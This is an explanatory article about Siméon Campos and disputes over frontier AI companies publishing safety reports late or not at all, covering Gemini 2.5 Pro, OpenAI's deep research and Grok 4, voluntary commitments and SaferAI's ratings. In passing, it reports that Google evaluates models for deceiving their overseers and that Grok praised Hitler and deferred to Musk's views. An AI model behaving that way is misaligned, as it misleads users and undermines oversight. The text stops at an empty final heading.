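# Siméon Campos on late and missing safety reports from frontier AI companies

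## Who Siméon Campos is, and what companies promised to publish

Siméon Campos is the founder of SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management and rates how well AI companies practise it. In 2025 he criticised companies that released frontier models (general-purpose AI models among the most capable at their release) before publishing a safety report on them, or without publishing one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was one such release. The report, usually called a system card, accompanies a model and describes how the company tested it, what risks the company found and what safeguards the model has. Google, OpenAI and xAI had all made public promises about disclosure in 2023 or 2024. These promises were voluntary, meaning no law enforces them, and much of the argument over whether anyone broke them is about their wording.

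Campos came to risk management from AI. According to an early biography, Foresight Institute's *Simeon Campos*, he worked on large language models for two years and co-founded EffiSciences, a nonprofit that has trained hundreds of French students in AI safety. He also became a technical expert at ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, the international and European standards bodies, where he worked on risk management standards for language models. SaferAI's standardisation lead, James Gealy, co-leads the European project on AI risk management, according to AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. Campos said in October 2023 that he had spent about ten months in the standards bodies and four to six months studying the safety standards of dangerous industries, focusing on nuclear power.

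Campos sets out his approach most fully in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (February 2025), on which he and his SaferAI colleague Henry Papadatos share first authorship. They and their co-authors try to apply the risk management methods of aviation and nuclear power to AI. Under the framework, a developer first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk that it commits not to exceed. It then chooses measurable warning signs, such as a model's score on certain tasks, and decides in advance how well its safeguards must work once a model reaches a given score. If the safeguards fall short, development stops until they improve.

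Campos ran SaferAI when the disputes of 2025 began. SCAI's *Siméon Campos* (2025), a conference biography from April of that year, lists him as founder and chief executive. He was still at SaferAI in December 2025, as a co-author of Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), which assessed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. By May 2026 his profile on the OECD's AI policy site, *Siméon Campos*, described him as founder and board member, with no executive post. The site's profile of *Henry Papadatos* lists Papadatos as managing director, but he already had that title while Campos was executive director, as their entries in Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* show. Campos therefore appears to have moved from an executive role to the board, but the public biographies do not date the move.

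### What a system card contains

The system card grew out of the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 to document a machine-learning model, including its test results. Their template covered ethical considerations but, according to *EvalCards* (2025), had no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments. Those are the parts of a system card that matter most in the disputes of 2025.

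Strictly, a model card describes the model alone, and a system card describes the whole product around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) treats a model card as a possible sub-section of a system card. In practice, journalists use the two terms interchangeably, and Google mostly publishes "model cards" where OpenAI publishes "system cards". Meta has a library of 22 system cards, many of which explain how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see in their feeds. Readers therefore can't reliably tell from a document's title whether it covers severe risks.

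The key part of a frontier model's card is the dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A good card also covers known weaknesses, which *Blueprints of Trust* describes as perhaps the most useful part for anyone adopting the system, because they can then add protections. Outside researchers can also learn from a card how a company tested its model. Campos and colleagues, for instance, recommend OpenAI's card for GPT-4o as a good foundation for other companies' red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out how it fails.

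A card leaves many questions open. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives examples of how published results can mislead. A company may report that its model scored "above human average" without saying which humans it means, though beating a random member of the public at virology is much easier than beating a virologist. Or it may report only the results of tests run with the safeguards switched on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it will be if someone gets around them after release. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns more generally that a complete report is evidence of good documentation, not of rigorous testing, and that developers may be tempted to present good documentation as rigorous testing.

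A system card is only modest evidence that a model is safe. If a company doesn't publish one, it may have skipped the tests or run them and kept the results private, and outsiders can't tell which.

### The White House promises of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection.

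The official text of the commitments is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the sixth of eight commitments, the companies promise to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, and on the uses for which each model is or is not appropriate. They "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include "the safety evaluations conducted", including those for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". It should also cover significant limitations in performance, the model's effects on societal risks such as bias, and what the company found when it attacked the model to judge whether it was fit to deploy. Such a report is essentially a system card, although that term does not appear in the text.

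The promise applies only to models "within scope", meaning those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The drafters gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. The text supports two readings of "current". It might mean July 2023, in which case any model stronger than GPT-4 was at that time needs a report. It might also mean the day of each release, in which case a company whose new model only equals its rivals' best would not have to publish one.

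Timing is even looser, since commitment six has no deadline. The nearest thing to one is in the preamble, which says companies have a duty to make sure that products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and that this duty includes "making the results of those assessments public". A critic can read these lines together as a promise to publish before release. A company can answer that "before" applies only to the testing, and that commitment six would have included a date if the signatories had agreed on one. The company's reading is not absurd, but the critic's seems closer to the purpose of the document.

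Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would hold the companies accountable. The companies intended the commitments to stay in force until regulation covering substantially the same issues took effect, and the text does not tie them to Biden's time in office.

### The Seoul promises of May 2024

The second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, dates from the AI summit in Seoul, which opened on 21 May 2024, though some press reports place these promises in February. February 2025 was the deadline for a related promise, that each company would publish a safety framework, its written plan for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen original signatories: Google, OpenAI, xAI, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta,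 Microsoft, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, G42, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Google and OpenAI signed both the White House commitments of July 2023 and the Seoul commitments. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was not among the seven companies at the White House, so the Seoul commitments are the firm basis for holding it to a promise. Tom Lue of Google DeepMind said at the time that the Seoul commitments would help establish best practices, and OpenAI's Anna Makanju called them an important step. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, said they showed that the major companies "agree on basic safety standards".

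The full wording is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the government text. In commitment I, the signatories promise to assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system". They should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". This is firmer on timing than anything in the White House text, but the timing applies only to the assessment, so a company that tests before release and publishes a month later has kept commitment I.

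In the opening paragraph of the Seoul text, the signatories affirm that they will follow "current best practices", one of which repeats the White House phrase about publicly reporting capabilities, limitations and domains of use. The text omits the White House promise of a report for each significant release and the list of what a report should contain. Commitment VII adds a duty to "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above", except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Companies should still share such information with trusted actors, including their home governments.

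Under commitment VIII, companies must "explain how, if at all, external actors" such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing the risks of their models, judging whether their safety frameworks are adequate, and checking that the companies follow them. The words "if at all" mean that a company doesn't have to use outside testers, but one that used none can comply simply by saying so, which makes silence hard to defend. In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the campaign group PauseAI bases its complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro on this commitment and commitment I.

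A missing system card is a clearer breach for some companies than for others. Google and OpenAI promised a report on each significant release within scope. xAI signed a general commitment to report publicly and be transparent, which a company could claim to meet without publishing a system card. A critic of xAI therefore has to argue from the purpose of the Seoul text as well as its wording.

### Why reporting matters to Campos

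Campos had set out his reasons for wanting disclosure well before the disputes of 2025. On 25 October 2023, under the name simeon_c, he posted an essay called *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. Its main target is company safety frameworks, Anthropic's above all, and system cards are not its subject. But it opens with an account of how other dangerous industries handle risk, in six steps:

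1. Define how much risk the project may run, in both likelihood and severity.
2. Identify the threats, using systematic methods so as to miss as few as possible.
3. Assess how likely and how severe each one is, and compare the result with the limit from step one.
4. Treat the risks, which means changing the project until they fall within the limit.
5. Monitor them while the project runs, in case the assessment left out something major.
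6. Report the plan, and how well it is working, to the people with a stake in it, especially those whom the risks affect.

Reporting is the sixth and last step because it depends on the others. A company that never set a limit can publish test scores, but it cannot say whether the risk is acceptable. Campos's reason for including this step is more about fairness than engineering. Most of the people who would suffer from an accident did not decide to run the risk, so they should at least know how large it is and what they are getting in return.

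He uses nuclear power as an example of this working. Engineers can argue with some confidence that the chance of a plant causing a large-scale catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000. He wrote that nobody could do the same for GPT-5, which was then a future model. Engineers know how fission works and how reactors fail, whereas developers do not understand why their models work. The American nuclear regulator requires reactor designs to have a theoretical rate of core damage no higher than once in 10,000 years, and the essay puts the best operating plants at about once in a million years. People who live near a reactor may distrust these estimates, but they have a specific number to dispute.

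A comparable number for AI might be falsely precise, because a reactor does one thing in one place while a general-purpose model may do almost anything for anyone. Campos grants that the task is hard, but answers that nuclear engineers faced a similar gap in the 1970s, when serious accidents were too rare to supply a failure rate, and that they developed methods for estimating one through practice. This is a good argument for starting, but weaker evidence that an AI company could produce a trustworthy figure today. Neither the White House nor the Seoul text requires one, so even a punctual and thorough system card, with its evaluations and safeguards, could fall well short of what Campos means by reporting.

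Campos also cared about when companies report. ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, encourages organisations to report to those affected by a risk, and he called this a "bare minimum" where the risk is catastrophic. Anthropic's policy at the time provided for such reporting after deployment. Campos thought this was a good start on accountability, but objected that the public would already have borne much of the risk by then. In the 2025 paper, he and his colleagues argue that a developer can do most of the work, including risk modelling and setting limits, before the final training run, leaving only measurements and some open-ended red-teaming for the weeks before release. If they are right, a company that works in this order will have much of its report ready by launch, so lack of time is a weak excuse for publishing late.

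## Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and reports that come late

Siméon Campos commented briefly on the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro twice in the summer of 2025. In July, TIME covered SaferAI's latest ratings of AI companies, in which Google scored poorly. TIME wrote that Google had released Gemini 2.5 "without sharing safety information", and quoted Campos as calling this an "egregious failure".

Campos (2025) was more specific in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk that FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, published in August. He said that Gemini 2.5 came out "way before the system card was released" and that it was "unclear if they run the evals [evaluations] before". He seems to have allowed that Google might have finished its tests in time and been slow only in reviewing the results. He gave the case as an example of companies testing their models irregularly, which he hoped the EU Code of Practice would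 reduce.

In neither remark did Campos say that Google had broken a promise. Journalists, campaigners and British lawmakers made that charge.

### What Google published, and when

| Date (2025) | Days after release | What Google published |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | The model, with no safety report |
| 16 April | 22 | A first model card, without dangerous-capability results |
| 28 April | 34 | An updated card with those results |
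| 9 May | 45 | A further update, covering a newer version of the model |
| Late June | About 90 | A technical report on the whole model family |

The first card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), had seven numbered pages and a cover, though press reports put it at six or eight. About two of those pages covered performance benchmarks. Google listed the kinds of safety tests it used, including dangerous-capability evaluations, but gave figures only for five automated tests of everyday behaviour. In text, for example, the model broke Google's content rules 3.6 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. The main safety limitations Google named were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy". The card did not show whether the model might help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Google said a report on its dangerous-capability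 tests was "coming soon".

It came twelve days later, as an update that TIME described that August as a 17-page document. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives results in four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automating AI research, and deceiving the people who oversee the model. In each area Google defines one or more "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. It also sets lower alert thresholds as early warnings.

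Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it crossed the alert threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks. On a new set of hacking challenges, the March version solved 4 of the 12 hard ones, which Google set at the level of an experienced professional. Google thought a revision within the next few months might reach the critical level, and said it had sped up work on safeguards.

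TIME's phrase "without sharing safety information" is right about the launch but was out of date by July, when Google had already published several versions of the model card and a long technical report. Campos accurately said in August that the model came out well before its card.

### Testing late, publishing late and publishing too little

The complaints about Gemini 2.5 Pro mix up three faults: testing a model too late, publishing the results too late, and publishing too few of them. Testing late is the most serious, because the company itself does not know what it is releasing.

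Google has always said that it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who listed "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" among those tests. Assurance evaluations are checks by Google staff outside the development team, mainly on content rules and bias. The quoted statement does not mention dangerous-capability evaluations.

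The April card did include the dangerous-capability evaluations among the tests "held prior to release". But that card was for the "Preview" version, so "release" may not mean 25 March. In the May version, Google removed the words "prior to release" from the sentence and described the dangerous-capability evaluations separately. This may have been routine editing, but it left the card with no clear statement that Google ran those evaluations before the public got the model.

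The May card also shows how Google could have justified a release without them. According to the card, tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made Google confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google sets its alert thresholds low enough to assume that if one model stays below them, no model developed before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. That assumption depends on gradual progress, so it is weakest when a new model is a big improvement, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was. According to the June technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google ran its full set of evaluations because the model showed "marked improvements across the board" over 2.0 Pro. The model crossed an alert threshold without reaching a critical level, so the safety margin held, but Google could only confirm that by testing the new model.

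None of this proves that Google tested late. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report that Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought the thin April card suggested Google still hadn't finished testing. Bankston also offered a more innocent explanation, that Google might be holding back finished results until the model reached all its users. The results appeared eleven days after that article, which fits either explanation. Campos's word "unclear" is therefore accurate for Google's internal tests.

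The evidence on outside testing is stronger. Google told TIME that it gave the model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, only after the release on 25 March. The June report says that outside groups had several weeks with the May version, labelled 05-06, but did not test the final version. The 28 April update had already mentioned "third-party external testers", so some groups may have started earlier, but Google has not said when. At least some of the outside testing, including the only government testing Google has confirmed, therefore came too late to inform the launch.

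Google indisputably published late. The public waited 22 days for any safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34 days for the dangerous-capability results. During those 34 days, many people used a model good enough at hacking to cross Google's own alert threshold, and the public had no way of knowing.

Google also published too little at first. Bankston called the April card "meager", and its few scores were hard for an outsider to use. For instance, Google reported in the card that the model's rate of violations in response to images was 4.2 percentage points lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's. In May, Google reported a reduction of 0.8 points for the same March model, explaining that it had changed its tests and that the old and new figures were not comparable.

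The later documents are much better. The June report describes how a team of experts posed as attackers planning a chemical or biological attack and found the model's instructions too general to be of real help. But Google did not name the outside testers in the report or say whether any government was involved. Google told Fortune that it would publish a full safety report only "once per model family". Bankston objected that specialised versions of a model, such as one adapted for cybersecurity, can behave very differently from the original.

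### Did Google break its promises?

Within days of the launch, Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and said that it broke Google's promises to the US government. Nolan and Kahn made a similar argument in Fortune in April, citing the White House and Seoul commitments and a G7 code of conduct from October 2023, which Google had agreed to follow. The argument holds only if the promises covered this model, an "experimental" release counts as a release, and a promise to report implies a deadline.

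Google's marketing largely supports the first premise, that the White House promise covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. The promise applies to models stronger overall than the industry frontier, and Google advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google's own table showed more mixed results. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, against 14.0% for the next best model, but 63.8% on a test of fixing real software bugs, against 70.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, a model can be stronger overall without winning every test, and Google did not argue in its statements to Fortune and TIME that the model was out of scope. OpenAI did make that argument in April 2025, when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model".

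Google did contest the second premise. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the card was missing because the release was "experimental". She said Google wanted to try the model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and would publish a card when the production version launched. But days earlier, Google had offered the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, writing on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

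Google also used the labels "Preview" and "Experimental" for the same model. The "Preview" card it published on 16 April gave benchmark scores from the experimental version of 25 March. In May, Google explained in a footnote that the model it had called "Preview" was now called "Experimental (03-25)". So the first card described a model that the public had already been using for three weeks. This went beyond the small-group testing that can reasonably come before a report, and the release's label would not matter to someone seeking help with a cyberattack.

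The third premise is the weakest, because neither set of promises includes a deadline for publication. Google told Fortune in early April that a report was "forthcoming", and later that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". If the promise was only to report at some point, Google kept it. Critics answer that people understand a promise to inform the public as a promise to do so in time to be useful, and that a company that wants two months should say so. That argument better supports the charge that Google broke the spirit of its promise than the charge that it broke the terms.

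The case against Google is stronger on the Seoul promise to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in testing. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK institute, but in April it did not answer when Fortune asked whether it had done the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accuses Google of explicitly violating this promise, but of violating only the spirit of the promise to assess risks before deployment. That distinction is roughly right. Google has a partial defence, because the June report describes what the outside groups did and what they found. But Google didn't answer the question about governments until August.

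### The British lawmakers' letter

Google responded after political pressure. On 29 August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 60 British parliamentarians from several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now lists 63 signatories, accuses Google of "a troubling breach of trust" and rejects the defence that the release was experimental. The signatories argue that a company has deployed a model once anyone on the internet can use it.

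They asked Google to do three things:

- Define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model.
- Publish a timeline for the safety reports on all its future models.
- State for each release which government agencies and other outsiders tested the model, and when.

The letter is less reliable about what Google published and when. It says that only a "minimal" model card appeared a month after the release, but the first card appeared after 22 days. It also omits the dangerous-capability results of 28 April and the June report.

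In reply, Google said that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, quotes its statement that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google did not say in the statement when the institute did its checks. The timing came out through TIME, as did the names of three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google had therefore given the lawmakers part of what they asked for, five months after the release. The Seoul promise on outside evaluations was loosely worded, so giving the institute the model only after the release was not clearly a breach, but it meant the institute could not warn anyone before the launch.

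The letter also divided people who worry about AI risk. In an online discussion, one sceptic doubted that Google had broken any commitment, since the texts of its commitments set no date. The sceptic thought Google was at worst third among AI companies at publishing test results, with Meta and xAI far behind, and argued that public release is a poor moment to focus on because most of the danger comes from companies' internal use of models.

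Defenders of the letter replied that Google had made its promise about public releases, and that excusing a breach would teach companies to ignore such promises. One of them considered the delay minor and objected mainly because it suggested poor testing before release. The sceptic eventually accepted that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments, but still didn't think these particular commitments mattered much.

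The sceptic also worried that requiring same-day publication would make companies rush their evaluations, and preferred a limit of a month after release. By that standard, Google's first card was on time and the dangerous-capability results were a few days late. The objection has some force against a same-day rule, but it doesn't excuse releasing a model before testing it, which is the fault Campos raised.

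### OpenAI's deep research

Campos's second example in the August talk was deep research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) is dated 2 February, and its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is dated 25 February, 23 days later. That gap is one day longer than TIME gives and almost the same as Google's.

However, OpenAI handled the delay better. A forum copy of its announcement, *OpenAI introduces deep research in ChatGPT*, includes an update of 3 February, one day after the launch. In it OpenAI said that it had tested the model, rated the risk as medium, and would publish a system card when it opened the tool to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan. It had done both by 25 February, when Willison (2025) noted the card and the start of access for Plus users, who paid $20 a month. Until then only Pro subscribers, at $200 a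 month, could use the tool.

OpenAI also says in the card that it ran its dangerous-capability evaluations before the launch to Pro users, and did further testing before it widened access. If that is true, OpenAI tested on time and its fault was publishing late. Pro users still went more than three weeks without the card's details, including that one outside tester had used the tool to find the communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence.

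Campos may have had a longer delay in mind. He said that deep research was "not officially called o3", but that the model was out well before its card. Deep research ran on an early version of o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, and OpenAI didn't release o3 and its safety report until 16 April, ten weeks after deep research. It isn't clear whether he meant deep research's card or o3's. In either case, deep research is a good example of a late report, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better example of a model that may have been released untested.

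### Google's model cards in 2026

Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, includes a card for each of its main Gemini models of 2026. The dates are 19 February for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 May for 3.5 Flash, 21 July for 3.6 Flash, 13 August for 3.7 Flash, 2 September for 3.8 Flash and 13 October for Gemini 4 Argon.

These dates show when Google published or last updated each card, so a first version may be older. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the list gives 27 June 2025, more than two months after the original card. Measuring a delay also requires the model's public release date. A rough check is possible for Gemini 3.5. Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Tulsee Doshi says AI’s next phase depends on user trust* (2026), written in the week of Google's annual developer conference, calls the Gemini 3.5 models the company's latest. This suggests that the 3.5 Flash card appeared close to the launch,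 probably with a much shorter delay than the 22 days of the year before. For the other models, the list shows that Google published a card but not how soon after release.

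## xAI's Grok and reports that do not come at all

Google and OpenAI published their reports late. In July 2025, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a safety report and did not say whether one would follow.

Campos discussed xAI in the same August 2025 talk in which he criticised the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. He said that people at xAI "in principle are not opposed to safety", but that the company is "so laser focused on scaling" that safety work doesn't happen or "happens very last minute". He saw this as an extreme case of a general pattern of companies putting other work ahead of safety, even though they don't dislike it. He presented this as his impression, gave no evidence for it, and did not name a specific version of Grok.

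He also thought, though he wasn't sure, that xAI's safety framework included no commitment to stop if the risk became unacceptable, and he noted that even xAI had adopted the idea of making individuals responsible for particular risks. Both remarks fit the later scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which gave xAI 10% for its rules on whether to go ahead with a model, the joint lowest of twelve companies, and 25% for assigning responsibility for risks.

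In the paper, Stelling, Campos and their colleagues also write that xAI released Grok 4 "without a model card" despite having committed in its framework to share evaluation results. That framework, published in February 2025, was still a draft at the time, so xAI could answer that it had not yet committed to anything in it. The Seoul commitments are a firmer basis for the complaint.

### The release of Grok 4

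Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported on 17 July that xAI had not published safety tests for earlier versions of Grok either. The company did not answer her questions about whether a system card existed.

The best-known criticism came from two researchers at rival companies, both quoted in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, complained that xAI had published no system card and no information about dangerous-capability evaluations, and said it was "unclear if any safety training was done". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless". He accepted that Google and OpenAI had problems too, but said they "at least do something, anything to assess safety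 pre-deployment and document findings", whereas xAI did not.

Barak acknowledged that criticising a competitor was awkward. The rivalry hardly matters for the missing card, which anyone could confirm, but more for Marks's suggestion that xAI had done nothing to assess safety, because he could not know that from outside the company.

Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, disputed that suggestion, but press accounts differ on what he denied. According to Nolan, he denied that xAI had done no safety testing. According to Al-Sibai, he said more narrowly that it was "false" that the company had run no "dangerous capability evals". The narrower version is safer to rely on, since both articles quote that phrase from him. He gave no results, and neither article quotes or reports him saying when xAI ran the tests. His reply therefore leaves open whether xAI tested the model too late, which was the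 most serious of the faults in the Gemini dispute.

Users soon found problems that a report might have warned them about. The week before Nolan's article, an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then admitted that when someone asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and could pick up the same name from a viral meme. When someone asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. The company changed the model's instructions and published the details. Asking a chatbot its name is a simple test, so these failures suggest that xAI did little to check everyday behaviour before release. They provide almost no evidence about whether the company had tested the model for help with weapons or hacking.

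xAI published its first model card in August 2025, the month after the release, along with a finished version of its framework. For Grok 4, then, the report did come, and the fault became the same as Google's.

In its February draft, xAI set specific capability thresholds, which it removed from the August version. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations exceeded the draft thresholds. The delay may have hidden this important result, since a report on launch day would have shown the model exceeding thresholds xAI had proposed five months earlier. xAI may have had good reasons to think the thresholds were set at the wrong level, but it did not explain the change clearly.

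### Why silence is hard to interpret

Without a system card, outsiders couldn't tell whether xAI had skipped its tests or kept the results private. If Hendrycks's statement is accurate, xAI did run some tests, but they may have been poor or may have found something alarming.

A missing report is still some evidence that a company did not test its model properly, because a company with reassuring results has a reason to publish them. The evidence is stronger if companies that test reliably publish their results. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a company tested its model properly. Suppose also that companies that test publish at launch 80% of the time, and that companies that don't test have nothing to publish. If no report appears at launch, the chance that the company tested falls from 50% to about 17%. If companies that test publish at launch only half the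 time, it falls only to about 33%.

These figures are invented, but they illustrate a real problem caused by the delays at Google and OpenAI. If companies that do test often publish late, a missing report is weaker evidence that a company hasn't tested.

A statement from an adviser helps a little, but a published report helps much more because it lets other people check whether the tests were any good. Even then, outsiders rely on the company's account of what it did. Stelling and colleagues see a similar problem with safety frameworks, arguing that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a company with good practices and sparse documents from one with detailed promises and poor follow-through. They give Grok 4 as their example of poor follow-through.

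### How SaferAI rates companies

SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024. Chow (2024) reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that SaferAI graded six companies. Anthropic did best, with 2.2 out of 5, and xAI came last, with 0. Campos explained that xAI had barely published anything about risk management. "My hope is that it's transitory," he said, and SaferAI could raise the grade if the company published something in the next six months. xAI published its draft framework about four months later.

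The second round came out on 17 July 2025, by chance the same day as Nolan's article on the missing Grok 4 card. The table also includes the later scores from Stelling and colleagues.

| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 out of 5 | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | "Weak" | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 14% | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | "Weak" | 20% | 20% |
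| xAI | 0 out of 5 | 18% | 16% |

For the second round, SaferAI used 65 criteria, which Stelling and colleagues describe in detail. They fall into four areas:

- identifying risks
- analysing them and setting limits
- treating them with safeguards
- governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them

One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological risks. A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework never mentions the subject, 50% for a moderately detailed treatment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Wording such as "we will" earns a higher score than "we may consider". SaferAI gives more weight to the criteria it thinks matter most, then weights the four areas equally in the total. In the paper, xAI scored 22%, 21%, 5% and 16% in the four areas, for an average of 16%.

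The scores are low partly because SaferAI holds AI companies to the standards of aviation and nuclear power. A company that matched the best score among the twelve on every criterion would reach only 54%. Campos did see some progress. He told Semafor that at first the companies "weren't even writing down their plans" (*AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025).

### What the ratings miss

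The two rounds are not directly comparable. TIME reported that SaferAI's method had become more detailed, which explained some of the changes in score. In 2024 SaferAI also considered everything a company had published, including system cards and research, whereas the later method covers only the safety framework. Stelling and colleagues sensibly argue that a framework is a lasting commitment, while a system card may describe something the company did once, and that grading every document would favour large companies that publish a lot.

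But under the new method, a company loses no points for a missing system card. xAI's score could therefore rise from 0 to 18% in the month it released Grok 4 without one. The score then fell to 16% after the August changes, although xAI also published its first card that month. In the February draft, xAI had committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and had planned to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. In August it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications and "may" notify law enforcement. SaferAI was right to mark the weaker wording down, but its rating rose when xAI's reporting was at its worst and fell as the reporting began to improve.

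The contrast with Google is even sharper on the criterion for public reporting of risks. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75%, the same as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They gave Google DeepMind 25% because its framework doesn't commit it to publishing system cards. Yet Google had published a card for its main model, though late, before xAI published any. Google had also promised such reports in the White House commitments, which the new method doesn't count.

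Campos told TIME that Google scored comparatively low, despite doing some good safety research, because it makes few solid commitments in its policies. Google DeepMind objected that the ratings "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". That is correct, and it makes the ratings a poor guide to what a company actually does, though they are useful for judging what it has committed to do. AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and model cards, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI placed Meta slightly ahead. But Campos's point still holds, because a company can quietly drop good work that it never promised to continue.

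SaferAI also has a potential conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati AI company, and then rated that framework third of twelve, at 24%. The paper discloses this, and SaferAI has published its reasoning for each of its 780 scores, so readers can check whether it was generous to G42.

### xAI in 2026

xAI revised its framework again in December 2025 and June 2026. By July 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* was calling the company SpaceXAI, though other sources still use the old name.

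xAI's grade from outside reviewers has fallen. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, has experts grade AI companies on a wider range of practices than SaferAI covers. The December edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave xAI a D and ranked it fourth of eight companies. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave it an F and ranked it seventh of nine, with a score of 0.65 on a scale where a D is worth 1.

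The complaint about xAI's testing had also changed. xAI now published enough for the reviewers to assess, which they said was hardly true of DeepSeek or Mistral, but one reviewer found "gaping holes" in what xAI published. xAI gave no data on whether its models could automate AI research and made a weak effort to draw out what the models could do. The reviewers also found that no procedure tied the thresholds in xAI's framework to release decisions, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". This supports Campos's earlier, less certain statement about the lack of a commitment to stop.

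Only part of the fall in xAI's overall grade concerns reporting. xAI also failed in the current harms category, where reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual abuse images of children. The institute had added two measures to that category since December, on safety incidents and military use, so the two overall grades are not strictly comparable. The institute's evidence ends on 3 June 2026 and may not include xAI's latest framework.

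The index is also not a fully independent check on Campos's organisation, SaferAI, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence to assess company frameworks, although the institute's own reviewers decided the grades. SaferAI also updated its own ratings in July 2026. For the index as a whole, the institute also sent each company a questionnaire about practices that their public documents don't cover. xAI had answered it for every previous edition but did not reply this time.

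## Why Campos expects voluntary promises to fail, and what he wants instead

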